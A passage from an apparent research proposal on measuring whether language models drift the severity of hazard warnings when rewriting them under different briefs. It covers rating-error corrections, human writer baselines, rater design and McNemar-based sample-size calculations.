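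Perez and colleagues fitted their lines to the first text and the text after 50 successive rewrites, whereas this experiment would use a single rewrite. They found that the pull was weakest when they asked models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, and stronger when the task left more freedom. This supports comparing briefs, although the models they tested are now old.

### False signs of a pull

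Rating errors can make a pull appear where there is none. If raters happen to score a source too high, they will probably score the next version lower, even if the model hasn't changed the alarm. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes the same mistake in trials of blood pressure drugs. The drugs seemed to work better in patients who started with very high pressure, but the pattern disappeared under a more appropriate analysis.

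Their simulations support a correction developed by Blomqvist. If k is the share of the variation in source scores that comes from rating error, then

corrected slope of change = (measured slope of change + k) / (1 − k)

The slope of change is b − 1. Suppose a model changes nothing, so the true b is 1, but a fifth of the variation in the source ratings is error (k = 0.2). The measured b will be about 0.8, which looks like a pull of 0.2. The correction gives (−0.2 + 0.2)/0.8 = 0, which removes the false pull. Researchers can estimate k by having two separate groups rate the same sources. If they underestimate k, some of the false pull will remain.

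Comparing briefs also protects against rating error. All five use the same source scores, so the error flattens all five lines by the same proportion. It can make a real difference between the warning and copyedit slopes look smaller, but it can't create a consistent one.

The researchers should also use one group of raters to select the mild and alarming sources and another to score them. Otherwise, some sources will qualify only because their first ratings were unusually low or high.

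The limits of the scale could also make general escalation look like a pull, because a source that scores 9 out of 10 can rise by only one point. Most of the alarming sources should therefore score low enough to leave room for a larger rise.

### Human writers and real texts

Professional technical writers and journalists would rewrite the same sources under the same briefs, with the same list of commitments and without AI. Their versions would show how far the genre requires a change in meaning. If they wrote a good warning without exaggerating the hazard, the genre wouldn't require the model's exaggeration. If they exaggerated as much as the model, register could still be causing the drift, but the drift wouldn't be peculiar to models.

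Abdulhai and colleagues set a good precedent by giving models the same drafts and expert comments that students in an existing dataset had worked from. But the students were revising their own essays, so they knew what they had meant. Professional writers rewriting someone else's message would be closer to the model's position. No writer should see the same source under two briefs, because they might remember their first version. With models, researchers can avoid this problem more easily by starting a new conversation for each rewrite.

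The genre average would come from a separate collection of published warnings. Nieth and colleagues used only human texts from before ChatGPT's release, to keep out model-written ones. They also repeatedly drew two separate samples from the same human collection and measured how much the samples differed. Researchers could do the same with warnings. If two samples of human warnings often differ by half a point in average alarm, a model whose warnings differ from the genre average by half a point hasn't clearly overshot it.

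Human raters suit this comparison better than Biber's grammatical features. According to Nieth and colleagues, those features become stable only in texts of about 400 word fragments or more, and many warnings are much shorter.

### Length, models and raters

Every brief should specify about the same length as the source, to rule out shortening as the cause. The instruction alone isn't enough, since 16 of 80 rewrites fell outside the range when Kaliutau told a model to stay within 15% of the original length. Software could reject such rewrites and request new ones, as long as it applied the same rule to every brief. Real warnings are often short, so this control would remove any effect that the genre has through brevity.

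The experiment needs to test models from several companies and report the results for each separately. In van Nuenen's study of personal stories, the average effect of a request to "improve" the text was more than twice as large for Gemini as for GPT-5.4, so results from one model could be misleading.

Two groups of raters would evaluate the texts. The first would read one text at a time, without knowing its source, its brief or who wrote it, and rate how alarming it sounds. The second would compare each rewrite with its source and mark changes in commitments, using the scoring scheme proposed earlier. If the same people did both tasks, a dramatic tone might make them more likely to mark a factual change.

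Headings make the brief hard to hide, because raters who see "WARNING:" will know what kind of text it is. The first group could rate the texts without headings, and a smaller sample with them, to show how much alarm the headings add. The second group would see the headings, since some headings state a grade of severity. Researchers should also give this group some unchanged texts and some with planted errors, to check how carefully it works.

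A model judge that has passed the checks described in the previous section could extend the study to more texts, but it should not evaluate its own rewrites. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of whether rewriting hides an author's native language, applied the same rule to the models that classified its texts.

### How many sources are needed?

The simplest outcome is whether a rewrite makes the hazard more severe without permission. Each source gives a pair of answers, one for the warning brief and one for the paraphrase brief. Suppose a study of 100 mild sources had these results:

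| | Drift in the paraphrase | No drift in the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the warning | 10 | 22 |
| No drift in the warning | 7 | 61 |

Drift occurred in 32% of the warnings and 17% of the paraphrases. Only the 29 of 100 sources with different results under the two briefs help to show which brief causes more drift. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual for statistical software, calls these discordant pairs. If the brief made no difference, they should split about evenly. By McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7 would then occur only about five times in 1,000.

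Before the study, researchers have to guess these proportions to decide how many sources to collect. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula from a 1987 paper by Connor. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it is

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

where p is the share of discordant pairs and d is the difference between their two proportions. If 22% of sources drift only under the warning brief and 7% only under the paraphrase brief, then p is 0.29 and d is 0.15. The formula gives 99, so about 100 sources would be enough.

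The number of sources needed depends heavily on the guessed proportions. If they were 15% and 10%, the study would need about 780 sources. The choice of test has a smaller effect. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version of the test is less likely to detect a real effect than the standard one. With the exact version, the 22% and 7% example would need roughly 110 sources.

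One hundred sources would also cover only half of the design. The main prediction is that mild sources become more alarming and alarming sources less so, and each part needs its own test. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, both would succeed only about 64% of the time. Raising that to about 80% would require a 90% chance for each test, or about 132 mild and 132 alarming sources if the proportions are the same in both groups. Rewrites of one source by five models don't count as five sources, because the models may all react to the same odd phrase.

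### Objections to the design

One objection is that the genre average depends on which texts the researchers collect. Recall notices usually concern products already known to be dangerous, so they may be more alarming than warnings in ordinary manuals. In the earlier example, raising the genre average from 5 to 6 would reduce the ratio from 1.75 to 1.17, and raising it to 7 would reduce the ratio to 0.88, which is no longer an overshoot.

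Choosing the collection in advance and matching it to the hazards in the sources would help, but any claim about overshoot will still apply only to that collection. The comparison between briefs is more reliable because it doesn't use the genre average. If the same source becomes more severe as a warning than as a paraphrase, the brief made a difference. The professional rewrites also provide a standard for each source. If professionals turned the source that scored 3 into warnings averaging 4, the model's 6.5 would be excessive even if the average published warning scored 7.

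Raters may also disagree about alarm. When Belem and colleagues asked people to compare certainty, agreement was only about 0.25. If a single rating of alarm were that unreliable, averaging 12 independent ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.8. With 264 sources, five briefs and three models, that would take about 47,500 ratings of the rewrites. This is a lot of work but feasible, since Röttger and colleagues collected 2.9 million ratings in their main study.

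If raters disagree because the text affects them differently, averaging their ratings won't help. An engineer may find "seal failure" routine, while the pump's owner finds it frightening, so the raters should come from the audience named in the brief.

Invented source messages may also be unnatural, and a model might add alarm to one because it sounds incomplete rather than because of the genre. If all the sources are real, topic and severity may vary together. For example, the mild messages might be about dripping taps and the alarming ones about gas.

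A compromise is to start with real messages and change one detail. For example, two versions of a message about a pump seal could differ only in whether a leak "leaves a damp patch on the floor" or "can spray hot oil." Kaliutau similarly planted changes in passages, but those came from a dataset of model-written texts. Human messages would be better here, because a model may have less to change in a text that already has a model's style.

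The study should also include some unedited messages. If the warning brief has the same effect on them as on the edited ones, artificial wording is unlikely to be the cause. If the effect appears only in the edited messages, it may not happen in ordinary use.
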